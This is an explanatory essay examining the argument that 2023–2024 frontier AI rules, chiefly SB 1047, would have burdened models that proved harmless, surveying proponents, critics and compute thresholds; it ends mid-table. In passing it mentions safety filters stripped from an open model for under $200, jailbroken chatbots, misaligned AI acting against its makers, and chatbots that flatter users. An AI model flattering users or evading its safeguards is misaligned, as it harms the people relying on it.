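# The argument that early frontier AI rules would have regulated systems that proved harmless

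## What is the argument, and which rules is it about?

In 2023 and 2024, researchers, campaigners and legislators, many of them in the United States, proposed rules for the most capable AI models. Some proposals called for developers to report to the government, or to test their models and publish a safety plan. Others called for licensing or a temporary halt to development. Few took effect. The models of those years, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2, caused no known catastrophe, so some opponents of regulation conclude that the rules would have imposed costs and prevented nothing. Critics of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, have made similar arguments, as have writers who think society should govern AI like earlier general-purpose technologies.

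### Frontier models, training compute and open weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so which models qualify keeps changing. GPT-4 was at the frontier when OpenAI released it in March 2023 and is far behind it now. The term entered the policy debate through *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a July 2023 white paper whose 24 authors came from universities, think tanks, a law firm and AI companies. It defined frontier models as "highly capable foundation models that could possess dangerous capabilities". A foundation model is one that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately wrote "could" rather than "do" because many of the practices they proposed apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. They also wrote that the models then on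 the market did not yet appear to have such capabilities. Other definitions go by relative capability alone or by the computation used in training, and *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) concludes that the term still has no agreed meaning.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A compute threshold is the amount above which a rule applies, and the rules of the period used figures such as 10^26 FLOP. Compute is relatively easy to measure, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, and a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. Compute is linked to danger through scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve as developers use more compute to train them. On that basis, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*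 (2025) treats compute as an imprecise stand-in for what a model can do and the harm it might cause.

The imprecision has two sources. Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, an article with the same title as the white paper, describe compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk, and either proxy can fail. A developer may reach the same capability with less training. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in one design might need only 10^24 in another that does more computing while it answers. A very capable model may also turn out to do little harm. For such reasons, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends compute thresholds as an initial filter for closer scrutiny and advises against basing high-stakes decisions directly on them. Such a filter will flag some harmless models by design, and how much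 that matters depends on what a developer has to do once its model is flagged.

If compute keeps growing at its recent pace, new models will also soon pass a threshold set above every existing model. Anderljung and Korinek cite an estimate that the compute behind notable AI systems was growing 4.2-fold a year, which amounts to a tenfold increase in about 19 months.

A rule that holds developers responsible for what others do with modified copies of their models also places a heavier burden on open-weight releases. A model's weights are the numerical parameters that training adjusts and that determine its outputs, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Meta released Llama 2 this way, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic kept the weights of GPT-4 and Claude 2 and gave customers access through their own services. A company that hosts its model can watch for misuse,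 add safeguards later or withdraw the model. Once thousands of people have copied the weights, the developer cannot recall them, and those people can retrain the model. Anderljung and Korinek mention a study in which researchers removed the safety filters from one of Meta's open models for less than $200.

### From the pause letter to SB 53

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, publishes an open letter calling for a pause. |
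| July 2023 | The *Frontier AI Regulation* white paper sets out options that include reporting, safety standards and licensing. |
| 8 September 2023 | US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley publish a framework for licensing advanced AI. |
| 30 October 2023 | President Joe Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with reporting duties for developers. |
| 7 February 2024 | State senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California. |
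| 28–29 August 2024 | Both houses of the California legislature pass its final text. |
| 29 September 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes it. |
| January 2025 | President Donald Trump revokes the Biden order. |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047. |

### Four kinds of duty

Proposals to regulate frontier AI asked for very different things, so an objection that is strong against one can be weak against another.

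The lightest duty is reporting. The Biden order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to require information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", its term for broadly capable models that might pose serious security risks. The companies had to disclose their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and their results from red-teaming, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. The reporting provisions did not require government approval for release. Anderljung and Korinek complained that it was unclear what officials could do if they learned that a company was about to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

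Rules that require testing and a published safety plan go further. The developer must test its own model for specified dangers, write a plan for managing them and publish at least part of it, but it does not need a permit. SB 1047 and SB 53 are both in this category, although SB 1047 also included a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Under the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model.

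Under a licensing rule, a company may not develop or release a model until a public body permits it. The framework from the Office of Senator Blumenthal proposed an independent oversight body and named GPT-4 as an example of the models it would cover. To get a licence, a company would have needed programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) described the framework as restricting work on models like GPT-4 to licensed companies. Defense One (2026) reported in June that a new presidential order forbids federal agencies to impose licensing or preclearance on AI products.

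A ban or pause stops the work altogether, at least for a time. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. It did not call for GPT-4 to be withdrawn. It asked developers and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

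### What SB 1047 would have required

The argument most often concerns SB 1047, which changed considerably in the legislature. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) analyses the March 2024 draft. That draft would have required developers to certify before training, under penalty of perjury, whether they could rule out hazardous capabilities. Those who could not would have had to adopt a list of safeguards, and a new Frontier Model Division would have reviewed the certifications. The bill that reached the governor included neither the certification nor the division, so criticisms of the March draft do not necessarily apply to it.

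The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models". Until 2027, these were models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, and some expensive modified versions of them. From 2027, a state agency could change the 10^26 threshold. The bill set duties for different stages of a model's life.

Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, make sure it could be fully shut down, and adopt a written safety and security protocol with a testing procedure. It had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and give the state's Attorney General the full version on request. The shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control, so Meta, for example, did not have to be able to switch off a model on a stranger's computer. But the duty to take reasonable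 care also covered many modified copies, so open-weight developers still faced legal risk.

Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer had to record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the bill prohibited the release. The developer initially decided whether the risk was unreasonable, but might later have to defend that decision in court.

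Once a model was in use, the bill required its developer to send the state an annual statement of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, and, from 2026, to have an outside firm conduct an annual audit. The developer also had to report any safety incident within 72 hours, such as a theft of the weights that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The bill also protected whistleblowers. For violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model that cost $100 million in computing, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million, before any damages.

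The phrase "critical harm" carried most of the bill's meaning. It covered four things:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carries out the attacks or gives precise instructions for them;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
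- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill put no number on "mass casualties", but it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm from a combination of programs to which the model had not materially contributed. These exclusions make the definition depend on something close to what researchers call uplift, meaning how much a model improves a person's ability to do something harmful compared with the other tools available. Under this definition, a model could also be involved in a great deal of fraud or harassment without coming close to a critical harm.

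SB 53 still addresses catastrophic risk but drops many of the duties in SB 1047. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the shutdown capability, pre-training requirements, mandatory audits and penalties tied to compute cost among the provisions removed. Developers now have 15 days to report most critical incidents.

### The argument in numbered premises

Set out in order, the argument runs:

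1. The proposed rules would have covered the frontier models of 2023 and 2024.
2. Those models caused no catastrophic harm.
3. The rules would have been costly.
4. So the costs would have bought nothing.

Premise 2 has an advantage that claims of this sort often lack. When a safety rule is in force and no disaster follows, its defenders can credit the rule. No licensing regime, mandatory pause or SB 1047 ever took effect, so none of them can take credit for the absence of a catastrophe. (The Biden order did take effect, which makes its case less clean.)

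Even so, the conclusion follows from the three premises only if preventing a catastrophe by those particular models was all the rules could have achieved. That is doubtful for some of the rules. Reporting gives officials knowledge they may need for later models. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework also covered privacy breaches, sexual deepfakes and election interference, and it might have helped with those even though there were no mass casualties.

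The argument also has two versions. In 2023 and 2024 opponents said there was no evidence yet of catastrophic risk, which is a claim about the evidence available when lawmakers had to decide. Later they could say that nothing had happened, which is a claim about the outcome. Either claim can be true without the other, since lawmakers might have had thin evidence shortly before a disaster, or good reason to worry about a model that then did no harm.

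The governor's veto shows that someone can make the earlier claim without being complacent about AI. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, but he also wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Some advocates of regulation had also allowed for the later claim. Anderljung and Korinek wrote in January 2024 that if AI proved less risky than they expected, governments might need to reduce the regulatory burden. On their view, a harmless record is a reason to loosen rules, which is a weaker conclusion than that nobody should have written them.

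Critics of the argument mostly reply in one of two ways. Some dispute premise 1, that the rules would have covered the models that proved harmless, because they say the rules were aimed at more capable future models. Others accept premise 2, that the existing models proved harmless, but say it can't be held against the lawmakers of 2023 and 2024, because nobody could know the models were harmless until people had used them.

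## Who makes the argument, and on what grounds?

Few opponents of early AI rules relied only on the harmlessness of existing models, and some did not rely on it at all. The investor Elad Gil and the policy analyst Dean Ball came closest, since both treated the absence of serious harm as a reason to wait. Jeremy Howard, Andrew Ng and Governor Newsom had other main objections, and they could have made most of them even if GPT-4 had proved dangerous. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who set out the normal-technology view in 2025, accept that people can do serious harm with AI but disagree with the regulators about where society should put its defences.

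### "Too early" in 2023

The investor Elad Gil wrote in *AI Regulation*, about six months after GPT-4's release, that it was too early to regulate AI. People were already calling for rules to address misinformation, bias, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and human extinction. Gil replied that nobody had a tangible example of these things happening "with any real frequency compared to existing versions without AI". A few scams involving ChatGPT would not refute this claim unless AI had made scams noticeably more common, which is close to what researchers mean by uplift. He called chemical attacks truly theoretical because nobody had set out the steps by which AI would lead to one or explained why existing safeguards would fail.

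Six months is a short record, though. An attack that took a year to prepare with GPT-4 would not have shown up in it, so Gil's observation was better evidence about everyday misuse than about rare disasters.

Much of Gil's essay is about what regulation does to an industry. He argued that it protects incumbents, drives work overseas and can stop a safe technology altogether, as he thinks it did with nuclear power in the United States. These arguments don't depend on whether AI is harmless. Gil called himself a "long term AI doomer" who expects AI to threaten human existence over decades, and he wrote that governments should regulate it once it does. He is arguing about when to regulate, and his argument works only if somebody can recognise the right time when it comes.

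Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, responded to the *Frontier AI Regulation* white paper in the month it appeared. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argued that a model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so no developer can guarantee that nobody will misuse it. A developer that had to give such a guarantee could offer the public only a restricted service. Its staff would still have the full model, and so would anyone who stole the weights or could spend about $100 million on training another. If AI then became extremely powerful, he argued, the rule would have given that power to a few companies and thieves. Licensing worried Howard most, because a licensing board would decide who may build the most powerful technology in the world.

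Howard also advised waiting, on the ground that we will "not truly understand the impacts of advanced AI until we create it". If AI progress stalled and the feared systems never arrived, he reasoned, the rules would have been unnecessary and might have let some companies capture their regulator. "That would be a shame, but we can live with it," he wrote. He could not accept the same rules in a world where AI did become overwhelmingly powerful. Howard therefore thought that regulating harmless systems would be the less serious mistake, and anyone who cites him for the view that it was the great danger of 2023 misreads him.

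### The opponents of SB 1047

In the summer of 2024, Dean Ball made the most direct statement that existing models were safe. In *The Timing of AI Regulation*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he called SB 1047 "simply premature" and wrote, "Currently available AI models are not dangerous." He argued that public policy is expensive, so its supporters need good evidence that the benefits justify the costs, and that they lacked such evidence on catastrophic risk. He thought AI progress might stall, as it had several times before. If it did not, lawmakers who waited would know which dangers were real and could write a better law. The federal government, which he thought better suited to the job than California, would probably act on the evidence too. Ball also disliked the precedent, because he expected many promising technologies in the coming decade and did not want legislators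 to regulate each of them on the basis of speculation.

Ball accepted that SB 1047 would not have applied to any model then available to the public. The harmlessness of those models therefore can't show that the bill would have burdened harmless models. It can only suggest that later models would be harmless too, and Ball was careful not to promise that. He wrote that he would not necessarily be shocked if a model demonstrated catastrophic potential soon, and that anyone who believed in exponential progress should expect it from the next generation. He found it believable that models could go from very little dangerous ability to a great deal in one step, because the damage from a cyberattack depends on the value of the target as well as the skill of the attacker. His case depended on a further claim, that governments would still have time to act once the evidence arrived.

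Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, compared a model to an electric motor in *Blenders Versus Bombs* (Ng, 2024). A manufacturer might put the motor in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng argued that if the law made motor makers liable for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful. He concluded that regulators should inspect the blender and, if necessary, ban the bomb. He applied this to a clause in the bill, as it then stood, that could make a developer liable if someone used its model to cause harm on the scale of $500 million. No developer, he wrote, could ensure that this would never happen.

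Ng wrote that no one knew how to build a model that people could not adapt to harmful uses. Retraining could strip the safeguards from open models, he wrote, and users regularly tricked closed models into giving harmful answers, a practice known as jailbreaking. He did not say that models were harmless, so he could have made the same argument even if someone had used a 2023-era model in a disaster.

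One weakness of the motor comparison is that a motor contributes little to what makes a guided bomb dangerous, and a bomb maker who can't get one motor will buy another. An AI model that supplied expertise the bomb maker lacked would contribute much more. The final text of SB 1047 partly distinguished these cases through its material-contribution test and reasonable-care standard, so Ng's objection fits the version he was reading better than the one that reached the governor.

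When Newsom vetoed that final version, he objected that it judged models by their size and cost rather than by where people used them. He said it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. But he also warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones, or more so, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

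Newsom wanted the kind of evidence that officials can gather before anyone is hurt. His examples were the guidance on national security risks that the federal AI Safety Institute was then preparing and his own agencies' analyses of threats to California's infrastructure.

None of these five opposed every rule, and what each would accept shows how far the objection went.

| Author | Does the case depend on harmless models? | Measures the author supported or would accept |
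|---|---|---|
| Gil | Partly | Export controls on chip technology; reports of incidents and near misses to a regulator |
| Howard | No | Disclosure to users; rules for high-risk uses; checks before anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure |
| Hyperdimensional (Ball) | Partly | A law fitted to demonstrated risks; action on deepfakes |
| Ng | No | Rules for particular applications, and bans on some of them |
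| Newsom | No | Safety protocols and enforceable penalties, if based on evidence |

Gil said more plainly than the other writers that it was too early to regulate, yet the incident reports he favored resemble a duty in SB 1047.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, made the fullest case against urgent rules in *AI as Normal Technology*. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025, after the bill had failed. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they do expect AI to have large effects. They reject the view that AI is like a separate species, which humanity could control only through drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs.

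Narayanan and Kapoor expect the changes to take decades. A laboratory can invent a better method quickly, but companies must then build products with it, people must learn to use them, and organisations must rearrange their work. Electric power took almost forty years to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same lag in AI. A survey found that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but this use amounted to 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. One company's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases when used in hospitals.

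The delay gives regulators time to deal with accidents. Hospitals, banks and transport companies already work under rules that apply whether or not they use AI, and a system has to work well in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. On this view it makes sense to regulate the use of AI, where the harm would occur, and to worry less about how fast developers improve their models.

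Slow adoption does not protect anyone from deliberate misuse, however. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that criminals do not have to wait for institutions such as hospitals to reorganise. Their argument about misuse is separate and concerns the balance between attack and defence.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to steal a password. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, because the fraud depends on how the criminal combines the email with other steps. If developers make the model refuse, they block honest users, and the criminal can split the work into innocent-looking requests. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work better, and they work whether a person or a machine wrote the message. They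 apply the same reasoning to weapons. "The risk of bioweapons is real," they wrote in 2025, but information about them is widely available online, and the best time to stop an attacker is when he tries to buy materials and equipment.

This position is much stronger than the claim that nothing has happened. A single serious attack would refute the claim that models are harmless, but Narayanan and Kapoor could still reply that filters or laboratory suppliers should have caught the attacker. Their position would be harder to defend if attackers kept getting through well-funded defences, or if an attack turned out to depend on expertise that only a model could supply.

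They also object on grounds of legitimacy, arguing that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their experience, many of the scholars who opposed California's bill did so for this reason. Those scholars did not share the bill's premises about catastrophic risk and thought the government was exceeding its authority. The objection would hold even if the bill had cost very little, but it depends on how controversial the premises are, which evidence can change.

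They also object to licensing on practical grounds. They consider it a form of nonproliferation, a policy of limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI. The knowledge needed to train models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so a government would need increasingly harsh measures to enforce the limit. The limit would also make the market depend on a few models, and a flaw in one of them would affect everyone who used it. Computer worms spread so widely in the 2000s partly because so many people ran Microsoft Windows.

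Narayanan and Kapoor criticise bills such as SB 1047, but they support transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, reporting of adverse events and protection for whistleblowers, and SB 1047 had a version of each. Their argument is therefore strong against licensing and against holding developers responsible for what others do with modified copies of their models, but weak against the reporting provisions.

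#### The claim that early laws would miss their target

Paul Ohm, a law professor, drew a more sweeping conclusion from their work in a June 2026 review for Jotwell, a journal that recommends legal scholarship. On his reading, laws written now against the catastrophic risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most things people can do, would "aim for the wrong targets and solve the wrong problems". Ohm took this from an analogy in the 2025 essay: at the start of the Industrial Revolution, people could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile.

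If Ohm is right, early rules would fail even if AI became dangerous, because legislators would have prepared for the wrong danger. His claim therefore doesn't depend on AI proving harmless, which makes it harder to test. The analogy supports the claim only for distant risks. Narayanan and Kapoor used it to explain why they did not describe the world beyond the one they were forecasting, whereas SB 1047 named specific harms, such as cyberattacks on infrastructure, that people could already describe in 2024. Ohm himself limits the claim. He says that Narayanan and Kapoor oppose only overly aggressive safety laws, with the vetoed California bill as their example, and that their argument does not extend to rules about present harms such as deepfakes. In his view, the main achievement of the phrase "normal technology" is to put the burden of proof on those who say that AI is unlike everything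 before it.

### Extraordinary interventions and resilience

The May 2026 essay gave a more exact account of which government actions need special justification. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it has these features:

- It is precautionary, which means that it restricts people because of harms they might cause and not harms anyone has demonstrated.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the company that built a tool which somebody else misused.
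- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

A measure can be extraordinary without all three features, and precaution is sometimes warranted. But a measure with more of them needs a stronger case, especially when a less restrictive alternative exists.

This test helps identify what kind of justification a rule needs, but it does not rank rules by how much they would have cost. SB 1047 was precautionary and put duties on developers because of what others might do, but it followed the normal legislative process. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that still regards the veto as correct, wrote in 2026 that the bill went through hearings, public testimony, floor votes and rewrites. The Biden order imposed only reporting duties, a far lighter burden, but the president issued it alone and, as Ball noted, based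 those duties on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents special powers over industry. A licensing law passed by Congress would have been more restrictive than either and would still have followed the normal process.

#### Encryption and bomb instructions

Kapoor and Narayanan support their caution with cases in which governments reacted to a new technology and later retreated. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime with their instructions.

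The federal government also tried to restrict encryption software, because criminals could use it to hide their communications. It imposed export controls, proposed that every product include a way in for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the restrictions had lasted, the public would have lost a technology that now protects it from criminals.

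Encryption is a good example of the danger of restricting a tool that defenders need. The bomb-instructions bill supports the argument less clearly, because it ended in a narrower law rather than no law, roughly as SB 1047 was followed by SB 53 in California. The essay also mentions dynamite, where a wave of terrorism led the country to accept a lasting expansion of government surveillance. It grants that nuclear nonproliferation, though enormously costly, was at least partly enforceable, because a weapon needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The essay argues that AI has no equivalent bottleneck and that rivals can match the best models within months.

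#### The alternative

They propose that society invest in resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, whoever or whatever causes it. For cyberattacks, this means paying experts to find weaknesses in the systems of schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, as well as in technology companies' products. For biological attacks, it means better screening of synthetic DNA orders, tracking dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI so that others can close the gaps they find.

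Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence is the history of computer security. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Society did not ban these programs. Defenders adopted them and had an advantage over attackers because they had fuller access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions are painful. When worms first appeared, teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites, and Kapoor and Narayanan think it plausible that government action would have reduced the damage.

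They have become more guarded on this point. In 2025 they wrote that advances in finding software flaws tend to favour defenders. In 2026 they wrote that AI might again upset the balance between attackers and defenders, that many under-defended institutions would be at real risk, and that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. They still think restrictions would gain a few months at most, because open-weight models are close behind the most advanced systems.

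Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the weak point of resilience is that governments have done little of it. It requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the US government is not known for providing. A legislator in 2024 who fully agreed with their essay would still have had to choose between an imperfect bill and defences that nobody had funded. They have shown that there is a less restrictive alternative, but for a decision made in 2024 it also matters whether anyone was going to build it.

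### The critics of the normal-technology view

The May 2026 essay was a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had raised the disagreement in friendly terms. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, called the original essay one of the best pieces of writing about AI. He thought the economic figures fit it: growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had looked vulnerable. But he then asked, "But what if it's wrong?" He worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still. Cars, he pointed out, never redesigned themselves into fighter jets. A country that reached this point first might gain a lasting advantage over the others.

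Kapoor and Narayanan report that Thompson also pointed to risks in computer security and biology, and to the fact that models can develop abilities their developers didn't expect. He thought this could justify rules that stop companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous. They replied that he had not said where such rules would end, or whether he would restrict open-weight models, require approval for every release, or limit the movement of researchers between countries. They argued that if supporters can't name a limit, people should expect the demands to grow with each new model. It is fair to ask someone who wants a new government power where it would end, but the question has less force against SB 1047, whose limits were written into the bill.

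The AI Futures Project published a longer critique, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The group also produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress accelerates dramatically within a few years. In the critique, the writer Scott Alexander and his colleagues disputed six of the essay's claims, including the claim that people should not prepare for risks that are not yet immediate. They expect AI to start improving itself in the next two to ten years, and to become so capable that today's assumptions about its limits no longer hold.

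Alexander and his colleagues argued that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones determine how quickly AI spreads. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but doctors had started using AI without waiting for their hospitals. They cited a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and Alexander, who is a doctor himself, thought the figure was about right. They added that their scenario requires only AI companies, the government and the military to adopt AI, and that AI companies face few obstacles to using their own products for research.

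The critics also disputed the claim that real-world learning limits the speed of progress. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited self-driving cars, whose developers needed two decades of careful road experience. The critics replied that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. They attributed the delay to how inefficiently current systems learn from data, and said nothing guarantees that future systems will be as inefficient.

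Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander point by point. In September 2025, they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that his response mostly talked past them because the two sides disagreed about what they disagreed on. They do not think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, since many limits on what AI can do lie outside the system. A better-designed AI would still lack permission to run a hospital, or the results of an experiment nobody has carried out. They also said that their central claim is about how technology affects society, and that it would hold even if the models improved rapidly.

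That answer deals with sudden economic transformation better than with misuse. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a second critique from May 2026, says that the most concrete catastrophic risk is biological. AI would only have to lower the skill a person needs to design and make a pathogen, without acting on its own. How quickly society adopts AI then makes little difference to that risk.

The same critique challenges how Narayanan and Kapoor classify risks. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by acting against its makers' intentions, a "speculative" risk because the true risk may be zero and further research may settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the uncertainty. *AI is Not Normal Technology* answers that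 AI is more like nuclear war, where the outcome depends on what many people will do and no measurement can reveal it in advance.

The right policy depends largely on whether AI risk is more like the risk of an asteroid strike or of nuclear war. With an asteroid, a government can reasonably pay for better telescopes first, and Narayanan and Kapoor accordingly want policy to reduce uncertainty through research and monitoring. The uncertainty about nuclear war will never go away, so a government that waits for it to do so will never act. AI seems to involve both kinds of uncertainty. Testers can measure whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen, but not who will try to use it. Even so, this critic concedes that the conclusions about resilience and decentralisation may hold even if the theory behind them fails.

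### Claims made with hindsight

On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, the White House adviser David Sacks wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported the post, and the economist Tyler Cowen reprinted it approvingly in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025).

Sacks thought a different prediction had failed, that one leading model would improve itself, leave its competitors behind and become a godlike superintelligence. He observed that the best models performed about equally well, that companies kept overtaking one another and that five American firms were competing hard, though he added that "this could change". He did not discuss whether GPT-4 had harmed anyone or what SB 1047 would have done, so his post does not make the harmlessness argument, though it is easy to mistake for it.

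If Sacks was right, the fear that a single company would gain control of everything is no longer a reason for strict rules. But the harms listed in SB 1047 could occur without one company in control. A terrorist needs only one capable model, and has more options in a market with many equally capable ones.

His White House colleague Sriram Krishnan went further that month, calling the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted him in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* (2025) and compared his reasoning to that of a critic in 1911 who says a 1906 warning about the growing risk of war between the great powers was false because there has been no war. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* similarly argued that policymakers might now relax because GPT-5 had disappointed people, even though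 AI progress remained rapid.

Mowshowitz's comparison is a good answer to anyone who declares a forecast wrong before its date. It also means that forecasters should give dates, because a warning without one can never turn out false. The AI Futures Project had at least given a range of two to ten years, which had hardly begun when Krishnan wrote.

Narayanan and Kapoor refused the support of people who had moved towards their view because GPT-5 disappointed them. These people had probably misunderstood the view, they wrote, since the two expected slow effects even if the models kept improving fast. They observed that AI had not manipulated elections in the way many people had predicted, but that most observers had been surprised by "AI psychosis", a harm associated with chatbots that flatter their users. They concluded that nobody predicts the social effects of AI well, which is as much a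 reason to distrust anyone who was sure there was no danger as it is to distrust rules aimed at one forecast danger.

Sacks was still arguing against the "doomer" mindset in January 2026, according to Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026). Newsom moved towards regulation, though he had never ruled it out. After signing SB 53, he issued an executive order in 2026 that requires AI companies seeking state contracts to attest to their policies on matters such as harmful bias. The R Street Institute accused him of abandoning his own standard, because the order defined none of its terms and applied to every AI tool regardless of risk.

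Ball's position has shifted since 2024, when he wrote that hunches about AI's future, his own included, were no basis for public policy. He later spent five months in the White House as the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and then gave an interview to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that runs a podcast. He put the chance of superintelligence within twenty years at upwards of 80 percent, and thought it would probably come in five to ten years or a little longer. He also said that the risks of misuse "do exist and are real". He mocked the idea that the law can simply hold the wrongdoer responsible, remarking that if a terrorist causes a pandemic, nobody will get much comfort from suing Al-Qaeda. He thought AI companies had some responsibility to reduce the danger themselves.

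This is hard to reconcile with Howard's 2023 view that liability for misuse is the normal way to deal with a dangerous tool. Yet Ball remained sceptical of most proposals to regulate AI. "Regulation invites path dependency," he said, meaning that an early rule can commit a society to a course that is hard to leave later. In 2024 his main objection had been that evidence of danger was missing. By the time of the interview he took the danger for granted, but objected that nobody yet knew enough about the form it would take to write a lasting rule.

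## Which models would the proposed rules have covered?

GPT-4 would have needed a licence under the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, but SB 1047 would not have applied to it. The argument's first premise, that the proposed rules would have covered the models that proved harmless, is therefore true of only some proposals. Most of the proposals defined their scope with a number, usually an amount of training compute, so they can be checked one by one.

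### How much compute the models used

Researchers estimate the training compute of a language model with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make the model's prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens:

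6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024 while California's legislature was considering SB 1047, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta used about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

OpenAI has not published the figures for GPT-4, but the research group Epoch AI estimates its training compute at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic has not published the figures for Claude 2 either.

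| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^23? | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | No | No | No |
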